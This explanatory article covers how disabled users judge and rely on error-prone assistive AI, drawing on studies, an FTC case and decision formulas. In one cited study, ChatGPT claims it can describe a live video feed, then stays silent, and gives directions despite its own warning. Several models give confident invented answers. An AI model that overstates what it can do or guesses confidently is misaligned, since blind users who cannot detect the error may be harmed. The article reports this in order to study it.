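# Relying on unreliable assistive AI: how users judge when to trust it and when they give it up

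## Assistive devices, assistive AI and what it means to rely on them

Assistive technology is any product that maintains or improves what a disabled person can do, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a screen reader (software that speaks the text on a computer or phone). Assistive AI uses a learned model, which infers its output from patterns in data and can be wrong. These tools now describe photographs for blind people, caption speech for deaf people, filter noise in hearing aids, help to steer wheelchairs and suggest words to people who speak by typing. Users often cannot perceive the mistakes, which makes it hard for them, their relatives or their clinicians to judge whether a user relies on a tool too much, too little or about right, and whether that user will keep using it.

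A blind man who photographs a medicine bottle and asks a phone app for the dose may hear "200 mg" when the label reads 100 mg, and he cannot tell from the answer that it is wrong. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, found errors of this sort in a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people in late 2024. The participants, all experienced users of such apps, tried one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that accepts both pictures and text. The researchers checked its answers against the photographs. Of 549 questions that the photographs could settle, the app got 22% wholly or partly wrong and declined to answer another 11%. For questions about text and graphics, 54 of 156 answers contained something false.

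Participants still rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, where 4 meant "trustworthy". Low ratings were rare and typically came when somebody caught the mistake on the spot. When one man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, the app answered no, but a friend beside him could see it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these percentages should not be applied to current apps. But the man with the bottle would have the same problem with a better model, because its wrong answers would still sound like its correct ones.

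### Five kinds of tool

Image description apps, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My AI, take a photograph and speak a description of it. Older versions used separate programs to recognise text, products or colours. Newer versions add a language model that handles the picture and the user's question together. As Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Misfitting With AI*, this lets a blind person ask follow-up questions about the same image.

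Automatic captions use a speech recognition model to turn speech into on-screen text for deaf and hard-of-hearing people in video calls, lectures and face-to-face conversations. A misrecognised word is displayed in the same way as the correct ones, and it is often a real word that fits the sentence.

Hearing aids amplify sound to suit the wearer's hearing loss. Some have used machine learning for more than two decades to classify the wearer's surroundings and adjust their settings, according to Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026) in *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort*. More recently, aids have begun to use a neural network inside the device to separate speech from noise. Mayo Clinic's *Reimagining the power of hearing aids with enhanced ear-to-ear communication* reports that most newly made aids use some form of neural network.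 Hanegan, Andos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 research models in *Hearing Smarter* and found that hearing-impaired listeners had tried only one in real-world conditions.

Powered wheelchairs have a motor, which the user usually controls with a joystick. Some now have shared control, in which software combines the driver's command with its own. LUCI, an add-on described in the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Birmingham-area sixth grader among the first in the country*, uses radar, cameras and other sensors to prevent collisions and falls from kerbs. When shared-control software has to guess what the driver intends, it can use a learned model. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), for example, is a research system that infers the user's next intended action from past movement and the surroundings. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke,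 Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does not guess the driver's intent. Systems of this kind are assistive technology but not assistive AI.

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices that supplement or replace speech, from signing and picture books to machines that speak a typed or selected message aloud. Speaking through such a machine is far slower than ordinary speech, and in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) see language models entering AAC mainly as better word and sentence prediction. Some AAC products already use AI. In *Introducing AI Features For IOS Apps* (2026), the manufacturer PRC-Saltillo announced AI message editing, translation and image generation for its four iOS apps. An error in AAC can be a fluent sentence that the user did not mean, and *I,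 Robot?* (2025), a first-person study of a personalised system, describes how much editing generic suggestions need.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief or feeling about how dependable a tool is, while reliance is acting on the tool's output or letting the tool act. This distinction follows Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems in cockpits, factories and laboratories. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They treat trust as an attitude, so many other factors can keep a user from relying on a tool they trust. For example, the user may have no time to start the tool, or starting it may take more effort than it saves.

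In the diary study, many participants skipped follow-up questions because they did not want to prompt the app repeatedly or felt awkward dictating to a phone in public. They relied on the app less without particularly distrusting it. Conversely, someone who doubts the app but has nobody to ask may take the tablet anyway. The score of 3.76 therefore measures trust and cannot show how many people would have taken the wrong dose. The researchers had also told participants not to make critical decisions based on the app's answers alone. Anyone assessing a user should ask how much she trusts the last few answers and what she did after receiving them.

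### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of the terms for reliance that goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about automation in general, and aircraft in particular. They defined four terms, and the assistive examples below are illustrations.

*Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off. A hearing aid wearer who turns on the noise program in a café and turns it off at home is using it in this sense.

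*Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the system or to make bad decisions. A clear example is a man who takes a double dose because the app misread the label.

*Disuse* means neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Designers set alarms to miss nothing, and because the danger is rare, most alarms are false. A wheelchair user whose chair keeps stopping for obstacles that are not there may switch off the obstacle detection and later hit a door frame that it would have detected.

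*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", leaving the person with whatever role remains. Griffiths and colleagues describe a possible case in AAC, a device that listens to the other speaker and composes the reply by itself. They simulated one with ChatGPT, which produced agreeable replies about the rain and a pub crawl, but nothing in them came from an AAC user. Abuse can also lead to the other two faults, since a person with no part in the conversation may let the device keep talking or refuse to use it.

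The term "misuse" implies that the user is at fault, which is often untrue. "Overreliance" (acting on wrong output) and "underreliance" (rejecting or not using correct output) describe what happened without assigning blame. A single bad outcome is weak evidence about a person's judgement, because acting on an answer that turned out to be wrong may have been the best choice available at the time.

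### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. Behaviour matters more to a person's safety than trust does, and it can be judged in the same way. Reliance is well calibrated when a person relies on a tool about as far as it is reliable for the task.

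Resolution is how closely a user's trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Calibration alone is not enough, as an older test shows. Granquist and colleagues, cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, found that Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, recognised 100% of the words in printed matter such as magazines and 13% of those on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. If a user reads equal numbers of words from each, the tool gets a little over half of them right. A user who expects that accuracy every time is well calibrated on average but badly wrong about both the magazine and the bottle.

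For single answers, resolution means how well a person's trust separates right answers from wrong ones, and the apps give users little help with this. In the diary study, the app's most common reason for refusing to read text was that it classed the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer anyway, so users could learn little about its reliability from either a refusal or an answer. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, describes a similar problem in Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*. He reports that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", based on his group's tests of 13 freely available models on tasks drawn from a survey of visually impaired people.

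Specificity is how much a person's trust depends on the task and on changes over time. A person with high functional specificity might trust the app for magazines but distrust it for bottles, while someone with low functional specificity has one opinion of the whole app. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change, becoming warier in dim light or after a software update.

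People who are more trusting of automation may be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One possible explanation, which Lee and See say needs more research, is that trusting people adjust their trust more readily as a machine gets better or worse. This is one laboratory result, but it is a reason not to judge a user's reliance by their general enthusiasm for gadgets.

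### Why the assistive user is not a pilot

These ideas were developed for people who could, at least in principle, do the job or check it themselves. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) builds that assumption into its definitions. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so gives the better result. Disuse is refusing the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when one's own decision would have been better. In the experiments, students looked at slides of terrain for about three quarters of a second and said whether they showed a camouflaged soldier. They then chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or a computer's. Among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

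The blind man with the bottle has no answer of his own to choose, because he would need sight to detect the error. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Seeing AI to read work documents, and it read a deadline of "10/01" as October 1st instead of January 10th. October 1st sounded plausible, but a sighted colleague could have caught the error by glancing at the page.

Users can check for some errors more easily than others. Another interviewee heard "Heetos" and knew it meant Cheetos, and others identify a tin by shaking it. A wheelchair driver can feel the chair swerve, and an AAC user who can read sees the wrong sentence on the screen, though correcting it takes time that the conversation may not allow. Assistive users also encounter errors often, which gives them practice in spotting the kinds they can check but teaches them much less about the kinds they can't.

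The risk of relying on a tool also depends on the fallback, the other way of doing the task if the tool fails. Alharbi and colleagues note that reaching a human assistant through an app can be slow or costly, and asking a neighbour to read a prescription means telling the neighbour about the illness. Some fallbacks have to be arranged beforehand. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes one called ScripTalk, which lets a phone read a medicine label aloud from an electronic tag on the bottle. This avoids guessing from a photograph, but works only if the bottle has the tag. Where errors go unnoticed or no fallback remains, reliance can become harmful dependence, meaning that the user ends up worse off when the tool errs, breaks or disappears.

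Refusing assistive technology also has worse consequences than refusing other automation. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot can still fly the plane, but a blind person who rejects an app's answer about a dose may not learn the dose that evening, and a person who switches off an AAC device may have only gesture and a few sounds left. To call either of them underreliant or overreliant, we need to know what else they could have done and how bad it would have been to do nothing.

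### Abandonment

Abandonment means that someone stops using a device they have obtained, for whatever reason. In *From abandonment to adoption*, Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026) also count replacing a device with one of a different type. The word suggests failure, and insurers often treat it that way. They may see an abandoned device as money wasted and refuse to pay for the next one.

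People abandon assistive devices for different reasons. One person puts a useful magnifier in a drawer because nobody taught her to use it, a loss that training might have prevented. Another stops scanning barcodes because he can find the right packet faster by touch, which is sound judgement. A third no longer needs her device because her sight has improved. A fourth needs a different device because his sight has declined until a magnifier no longer helps. All four cases count as abandonment, so an abandonment rate, such as the roughly 29% that Barak Ventura and colleagues quote from research in the 1980s and 1990s, does not by itself measure how many devices failed their owners. Hardly any such rates exist for AI apps, and Barak Ventura and colleagues describe current claims about why people stop using them as hypotheses that still need testing.

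Persistence, meaning continued use at a stated time after a device is supplied, is ambiguous in the same way. A man who never doubts his app's reading of a label would be counted as a success, even if the app is sometimes wrong.

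## Comparing what a tool is advertised to do with what it does for its users

To tell whether someone relies on a tool too much, we need to know how often it is right on that person's tasks. The easiest accuracy figure to find is usually the maker's. That figure may be accurate but a poor guide for a particular user if the maker tested the tool on easier material or measured something other than what the user needs.

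### How to read a capability claim

Anyone choosing or reviewing a tool can put five questions to the maker.

1. What did you measure? A hearing aid can remove a lot of noise without helping its wearer to understand more words.
2. Whose data did you use? Sighted people's photographs are mostly sharp and centred, while a blind person's may be blurred or cut off half the label. It also matters whether the model trained on examples from the same collection as the test.
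3. What were the conditions? A score for one English speaker in a quiet room may not hold for a family dinner.
4. Which errors count? An average gives a wrong colour the same weight as a wrong dose. Many scores also treat a refusal like a wrong answer, although a refusal is usually much safer.
5. What can the tool not do, and how would a user find that out before relying on it?

If the maker cannot answer one of these questions, the claim may still be true, but the user should treat the tool as untested on that point.

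Suppose a maker advertises captions that are 95% accurate. The usual measure behind such a figure is the word error rate. A tester writes down what the speaker really said, counts the words that the software replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word accuracy is one minus this rate, so 95% accuracy means five errors per 100 words. At 150 words a minute, that is 7 or 8 errors every minute, or about 75 in a ten-minute medical appointment. If errors fell at random, only 54% of twelve-word sentences would have no errors (0.95 to the twelfth power).

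Errors tend to cluster, however, because they share causes such as an unfamiliar accent or a noisy room. Imagine a conversation of 150 words a minute. One person speaks 120 of those words, and the captions get 99% of them right. The other speaks 30, and the captions get 79% right. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but a deaf person following the conversation would lose about a fifth of what the second speaker says.

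The harm a caption error does depends on which word is wrong. Dropping "um" counts as one error, and so does changing "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty milligrams". A useful accuracy claim would therefore give separate figures for numbers, names and negatives such as "not". A deaf user can get a rough figure of her own by asking a friend to read aloud a page of doses and dates, then comparing the captions with the page.

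### AI visual assistants on blind people's own pictures

Søgaard told Hildebrandt that the standard tests for image models mostly use pictures that sighted people took, with a clear subject and an obvious answer. His group wanted harder, more realistic material. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments. The respondents' main complaint was inaccuracy, and many found it hard to verify what an AI model told them.

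The researchers then tested 12 freely available models. For photographs, they used VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. For video, they used clips that blind and low-vision people had filmed of household objects, but the researchers wrote the questions about the objects and scenes themselves instead of using questions from the people who filmed them.

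| What the model had to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer blind people's questions about their photographs, in English | 40.2% | 75.6% |
| Answer such questions in 34 languages | 16.9% | 44.9% |
| Name everyday objects in a video | 52.2% | 69.8% |
| Name assistive objects in a video, such as a Braille device | 20.8% | 44.2% |
| Give an object's colour, shape or number | 56.0% | 78.2% |
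| Say where an object is | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| Recognise that the video cannot answer the question | 7.7% | 17.7% |

It matters whose data a maker used. PaliGemma, a Google model, had the best result for photographs, 75.6% on the English questions, but its training had included VizWiz data. On the translated questions it came last, with 16.9%, partly because it often answered in English. A maker could truthfully advertise the 75.6%, but a blind person who speaks Greek would learn almost nothing from it.

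Models did worst on questions where the correct answer was that the video did not show enough to tell. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the clip did not contain the answer. The test may exaggerate this fault somewhat, because some of these questions took the form "Is there an X in the image?" and the only correct answer was "not enough information", even though many people would accept a plain "no".

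The researchers also tried telling the models to reply "not enough information" when necessary. All of them improved, but most still got no more than half of the unanswerable questions right. Two improved dramatically but also began refusing questions they could have answered. For a blind user, this replaces some overreliance with underreliance, because she goes without information the tool could have given her.

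Søgaard's 2026 warning that the hardest questions get the most confident answers comes from this same study, so it isn't separate evidence. The researchers measured whether models answered or declined, not how confident the answers sounded. Hildebrandt gives the number of models as 13, but the paper lists 12.

All 12 models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 app will perform. The diary study found a similar fault in GPT-4o, but neither study covers the models people use now. A user with a sighted helper can check a current app for this fault in a few minutes. The helper covers the dose on ten medicine labels, and the user photographs each one and asks for the dose, so any number the app gives is a guess.

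### Live video

Live video suggests that a tool can watch continuously, whereas a photograph only lets the user ask about one moment. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight blind or low-vision people, who used the video mode that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in December 2024. Their tasks included comparing spice bottles, finding an umbrella in a room and locating a lift. Two researchers went with them and stepped in when necessary. The study shows where the tool worked and where it failed, but it did not produce a success rate, and eight people would be too few for a reliable one.

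ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the answer was in view. One man with low vision held up three chocolate bars, and it correctly picked out the one with 70% cocoa. It also told a blind man how to tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare, then read him the label.

When the answer was not in view, ChatGPT often answered from general knowledge. When a woman asked about the calories in her juice cartons, it said such drinks typically have 150 to 170 per serving. The cartons in the test had 100 or 35. The wrong answer sounded as plausible as the right one would have.

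Directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and all eight participants raised this as a problem. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It also could not keep up a running description, although it claimed it could. When one man said he suspected it would describe nothing new unless he asked, ChatGPT replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and would describe things as he moved. He then panned the phone around the room, and it stayed silent. Another participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

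The tool itself can be a source of false claims about what it can do, since a user who asks may get an answer as unreliable as any other. It is better to try the task once in a safe place, with someone watching.

### The accessiBe case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, concluded a case against accessiBe. The company sells website owners accessWidget, an AI plug-in meant to make their sites usable by disabled people. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would immediately meet 30% of the requirements in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, and that AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours and then rescan the site every day. The most popular plan cost $490 a year.

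The FTC based its allegations on manual testing, because experts say that no automated tool can determine on its own whether a site meets the standard. It alleged that some websites still had serious barriers with the plug-in installed. Pictures on a website should have a short written description for screen readers to read aloud. On one site, for example, the description for a picture of steak was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On a mortgage calculator, a sighted visitor saw a down payment of 20%, but a screen reader read out only the word "text". Some pages trapped keyboard users in a search box. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested.

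The plug-in also had limits that the advertising did not make clear. It did not fix PDF files, audio or video unless the owner bought additional services. It also did not fix pages on other companies' sites, so a customer might browse a shop successfully and then be unable to pay. The FTC alleged that accessiBe disclosed these limits, if at all, only in its terms of service, blog posts and less prominent pages of its website. The company had also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including one for $1,900.

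The FTC's *Decision and Order* of April 2025 requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. The payment is formally monetary relief, not a fine, and the FTC described it in letters to members of the public as redress for consumers. For 20 years, accessiBe may not claim that its automated products can make any website meet the standard unless it has reliable evidence, meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. It must also tell customers before they pay that the product does not fix other companies' pages. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

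The FTC did not publish how many sites it tested or what share failed. A few failures are enough to disprove a claim about "any website", but a blind shopper cannot work out from them how often she will meet a broken page. Unlike in the other cases here, the person who buys the tool is not the person who relies on it. A sighted website owner who never uses a screen reader is unlikely to notice that the descriptions are wrong.

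### Hearing aids with AI noise reduction

A check of a hearing aid's advertised benefit should start with what the maker measured. Phonak, a large manufacturer, sells an aid called the Audéo Sphere with a separate chip for AI noise reduction. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*, a laboratory study that used this aid, reports the company's figures of 22 million sound samples in the training set and a maximum improvement of 10 decibels in the signal-to-noise ratio "under optimal conditions". That is a tenfold increase in the power of the speech relative to the noise. The ratio describes the sound that comes out of the aid and doesn't measure how many more words a person with damaged hearing will understand.

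Folkeard and colleagues tested that with 20 experienced hearing aid wearers, whose average age was about 76. Each wore the Sphere in a soundproof booth and repeated sentences while noise played at the same level as the speech. The researchers switched between four settings without telling the wearers which was on:

- no noise processing
- AI noise reduction alone
- directional microphones, which favour sound from one direction, with conventional noise reduction
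- directional microphones with AI noise reduction

The results depended on where the talker was and on the kind of noise. One condition, with the talker in front and other people talking around the listener, was close to the crowded restaurant that many buyers have in mind. In that condition, the two settings with directional microphones improved recognition by an average of 25% over the two without. Adding AI to the directional microphones was not significantly better than adding conventional noise reduction, and AI alone was not significantly better than no processing.

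AI did help in other situations. Directional microphones with AI scored about 12 points higher than the conventional combination on an adjusted percentage scale when the talker was at the side and other people were talking, and about 11 points higher when the talker was in front and the noise was a steady hiss. On average across all the conditions, wearers rated directional microphones with AI as taking the least effort, which matters to someone who is exhausted after an hour with other people.

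Staff of Sonova, which owns Phonak, co-wrote the study, so it was not independent. It is still more informative than the 10-decibel figure because it compares AI with technology that a buyer may already own. An AI aid's claimed advantage over "no processing" may come mostly from its directional microphones.

*DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* (2025) reports a larger advantage for people with a cochlear implant in one ear and a hearing aid in the other. An AI hearing aid brought them an average benefit of 40% in noise, against 21% for a conventional one. Most of them listened to speech 5 decibels louder than the noise, an easier condition than the booth test, and some got the maximum score. The result may not apply to people who wear two hearing aids.

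Some hearing aid tests use no human listeners. In one part of *An Intelligent Directionality System for Hearing Aids Incorporating Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers measured word recognition with speech-to-text software. This method treats every aid identically and avoids tiring anyone, and the researchers offer it as a complement to tests with people. The software does not have a hearing loss, so its score cannot replace a wearer's.

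Few independent tests have measured how well people understand speech in noise with the AI hearing aids now on sale. Many research models also lack tests with human listeners. Of the 46 that Hanegan and colleagues reviewed, 20 had none, and only two ran on the hearing aid itself. Only ten were clearly fast enough for a hearing aid, where a delay of more than 5 to 10 milliseconds makes wearers' own voices sound strange or echo. The review covers work published up to August 2025, mostly on prototypes, so it cannot show how well a new commercial aid works.

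A buyer can ask the audiologist to set up two programs on the same hearing aid, one with AI noise reduction and one with conventional noise reduction, both using directional microphones. She can then try them in her usual café without knowing which is which. One afternoon proves little in general, but it tests how well each program works for her there.

### How overstated claims affect users

An exaggerated accuracy figure makes checking seem like a waste of time. If a blind man believes that his app misreads one label in a hundred, asking a neighbour to check every label seems excessive, but he needs that help if the app really misreads one in five. His own experience may never correct the belief, because he takes the wrong answers he doesn't notice for correct ones. One of Chang's participants said the conversational voice gave "that false sense of security".

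Exaggerating a tool's range of uses tends to disappoint users. They try an advertised task, the tool obviously fails, and they may then stop using it even for the tasks it does well. ChatGPT described a souvenir cup quite well for one woman in Chang's study and gave her ideas about where to look for an umbrella. After it gave several vague answers to specific questions, she said she wouldn't use it as it was. People with low functional specificity, who judge a tool as a whole rather than task by task, are especially likely to react like this.

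The difference depends on whether the user can perceive the failure. Everybody noticed when ChatGPT stopped describing the room. Giving directions is also outside the tool's real range, but a blind person may follow a wrong direction for some distance before discovering the mistake, and could be hurt. Overstating a tool's range can therefore also lead to overreliance, when the tool attempts a task it cannot do and gives a plausible answer.

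This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. None of these studies gave one group of users an accurate claim and another an inflated one, then compared how often each group checked. Nor did they follow users long enough to see whether disappointment led them to give up the tool. Hearing aid researchers have studied more directly whether expectations predict later use.

### Do disclaimers and rapid improvement answer the criticism?

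Makers' warnings about errors do not always reach users. ChatGPT's video mode showed a warning not to use it for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. But Chang and colleagues found that the text disappeared quickly and that screen readers could not read it, so it did not reach blind users. ChatGPT then contradicted the warning by giving directions when people asked for them.

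The accessiBe order requires disclosures to be hard to miss and easy to understand, and nothing else in the same communication may contradict them. If an advertisement uses both sound and pictures, the disclosure must be made in both. When the advertising targets a particular group, reasonable members of that group must be able to understand the disclosure. These rules bind only accessiBe, but they work well as a test of any maker's warning, which a silent message that disappears from a blind person's screen would fail.

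Even a warning that reaches the user may not help her much if it is too general. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a cereal box and a medicine bottle, so it gives her no reason to check one more carefully than the other. With a more specific warning, such as "This app often misreads text on curved surfaces", she would know when to find another way of reading the label.

Makers also say that critics are judging old versions. In *Reaffirming Our Commitment to Accessibility*, accessiBe called the FTC's information outdated, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and said that the testing methods may have been flawed and that it could not reproduce many of the alleged errors. It now has a new engine and offers manual testing alongside the automated product. These are reasonable points, since the FTC did not date most of the errors it described. But accessiBe gives no test results for the new engine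 and does not address the allegation about its own testers. It also says that the complaint focused on paid endorsements and caveats to its claims, whereas the FTC's first charge was that its central claim about meeting the standard was false, misleading or unsupported.

AI models improve very quickly, and a little training sometimes removes a specific weakness. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that a Meta model could hardly read Braille from pictures, scoring 8.5 out of 100 on a text-matching measure. After they trained it on Braille examples, it scored about 85, with most of the gain coming from the first 30,000 examples. Getting models to recognise unanswerable questions proved harder, at least by changing their instructions. A better average score is therefore weak evidence that a particular fault has gone. The maker should repeat the test that the old version failed and publish the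 result for the version on sale. Until then, the user has good reason to think the new version is better overall, but she doesn't know how often it will misread her medicine.

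## Deciding when an answer can be used unchecked, and measuring reliance

Even a user who knew exactly how often her app misread labels would have to decide what to do with each answer. She can act on it, check it first, do the task without the app, or skip the task. The best choice depends on how often the app is right, how much harm a mistake would do, how much time and effort a check would take, and how many mistakes the check would catch.

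### The value of each choice

A simple version of this decision needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is right
- b, the gain from acting on a right answer, compared with having no answer
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer, compared with having no answer
- u, the effort of using the tool
- c, the cost of a check
- d, the chance that the check catches an error when there is one

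The gains, losses and costs must be in the same unit, and minutes work well. A loss counts as 5 minutes if the user would give up to 5 minutes to avoid it.

If she acts on the answer unchecked, she gains b when it is right, loses L when it is wrong, and spends u either way:

value of unchecked use = pb − (1 − p)L − u

If she checks first and throws away any answer that fails, only the errors that slip past the check can hurt her. She also pays for the check:

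value of checked use = pb − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c − u

The only differences between the two are the loss that the check prevents and the cost of the check. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − p)dL > c

Not using the tool has a value of zero. If the other two options both have negative values, she should not use the tool for that task, though it may still be useful for other tasks.

### A soup can and a medicine label

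Suppose an app reads labels correctly 95% of the time (p = 0.95). A right answer is worth 10 minutes, using the app takes 1 minute, and a check takes 2 minutes and catches 90% of errors. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Soup can (L = 5) | Medicine label (L = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use | 8.25 minutes | −491.5 minutes |
| Checked use | about 6.5 minutes | −43.5 minutes |

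She loses 5 minutes if she opens the wrong soup. Checking takes 2 minutes and would save her less than 15 seconds on average, so she should open the can without checking.

If she takes the wrong dose, she loses 10,000 minutes, or about a week. One answer in 20 is wrong, so the average loss from unchecked use is 500 minutes per label. The check reduces that to 50 minutes, still far more than the answer is worth. With these numbers, the app is worth using for medicine only if the check catches more than 98.7% of errors.

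If everything except L stays the same, unchecked use is best for losses up to about 44 minutes. Checked use is best from there to 1,300 minutes, and beyond that she should not use the app. Blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) made a similar distinction. They were happy with short answers when little was at stake, but for medicine labels they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

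The figure for medicine also assumes that she loses only 10 minutes' worth of benefit by going without the answer, which is unrealistic if she needs the medicine tonight. If knowing the dose is worth 600 minutes to her, using the app is worth 69 minutes without a check and 517 with one, so using it with a check is much better than going without. If a neighbour can read the label correctly for 20 minutes' worth of trouble, asking him is worth 580 minutes, which is better still. An assessor should therefore find out whether the neighbour was available before calling her overreliant for using the app.

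### What can change the result

The quantity d is the hardest to estimate. Blind people check image descriptions by using their other senses, retaking the photograph from another angle or running it through several apps, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). A check catches an error only if it doesn't make the same error. A second photograph helps if glare caused the mistake, but may not help much if the model gives a typical dose instead of reading the label. Two apps may run on the same model. If the second app repeats half of the first app's mistakes, comparing them can catch at most 50% of errors, and the value of checked use for the original medicine label falls from −43.5 to −243.5.

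Checks can also reject right answers. If a check rejects a tenth of them, the average loss is about a minute for the soup buyer and nearly an hour for the woman who values the dose at 600 minutes.

Models of office work can mislead here because they assume that the worker could do the task without AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and use the result unchecked, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who catches an error redoes the task, so checking helps only because the worker can do the task. If we set that ability to zero, as for a blind person reading print, the model implies that checking is never worthwhile. The formula above avoids this result because it treats a wrong dose as worse than no dose.

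One of Huang and colleagues' findings still applies here. They show that a tiny difference in people's ability to check can completely change the best choice, even if nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI. In the original medicine example, a person whose check catches 98% of errors should not use the app, while one whose check catches 99% should. Two clients with similar skills may therefore both be right even if one uses the app and the other doesn't.

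Some losses are also hard to express in minutes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent carrying out a long task. The paper acknowledges that its model counts only time and so leaves out harms such as an email sent to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file. It suggests studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system is thought to be. Individuals can set a similar rule for themselves, such as never taking a new medicine based only on the app's answer.

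A fixed rule also saves effort, which is limited. In *PA-User* (2026), a computer simulation of people deciding whether to accept, verify or discard online content, every check uses up part of an effort budget. Someone who checks every food tin may have little patience left to check their medicine.

### How many right answers justify no longer checking

Rearranging the condition above shows that checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below c/(dL). For the soup can, she can skip the check if the app is wrong less than 44% of the time. For the medicine label, the error rate must be below about 1 in 4,500.

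To know that the error rate is so low, she needs a record of answers she has checked. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a mathematical study of the time AI saves, uses a standard statistical rule to estimate how many. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, a user needs a run of correct answers about as long as 3 divided by that threshold. For the medicine label, that means roughly 13,500 labels in a row. For soup cans, the threshold is too high for this rule to be accurate, and the exact calculation gives six cans.

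Personal experience can therefore justify trusting the app with soup, but no one will ever read enough medicine labels to justify trusting it with those. For medicine, she needs either a large published test of the app on labels like hers or a check of every answer. Any check has to be good enough to reveal an error.

Lijo also calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging the error rate. In his example, a worker takes 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 to fix it, but loses 600 minutes if the error is missed. The AI is wrong in more than about 8.5% of drafts. A worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses the worker only 7 minutes.

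This suggests that doubting a tool too much is better than doubting it too little, but the result may not hold for many assistive users. In Lijo's model, excessive doubt only leads to extra checking, but it may lead a blind person to give up on the answer, which can be a much greater loss than 7 minutes. The model also assumes that longer checking keeps revealing more errors, while someone who can only ask the same app again soon stops learning anything new. Lijo tested the prediction about trusting too much only on AI reviewers. When he told a reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

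### Measuring reliance from a record of answers

An assessor can start measuring how someone actually uses a tool by recording which outputs the person accepts. For example, three users might see the same 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. One accepts everything. A selective user rejects 20 right outputs and 5 wrong ones. A third user accepts 90% of outputs at random, and the table gives this user's average results.

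| | Accepts everything | Selective | Accepts 90% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 70 | 81 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 22% | 10% |
| Outputs treated correctly | 90 | 75 | 82 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Measuring reliance requires both. If a tool is right on 90 of 100 outputs and a user accepts 90 at random, his reliance looks perfectly calibrated because his acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy. But he would accept about 9 of the 10 wrong outputs. He has no resolution, meaning that he is just as likely to accept a wrong output as a right one.

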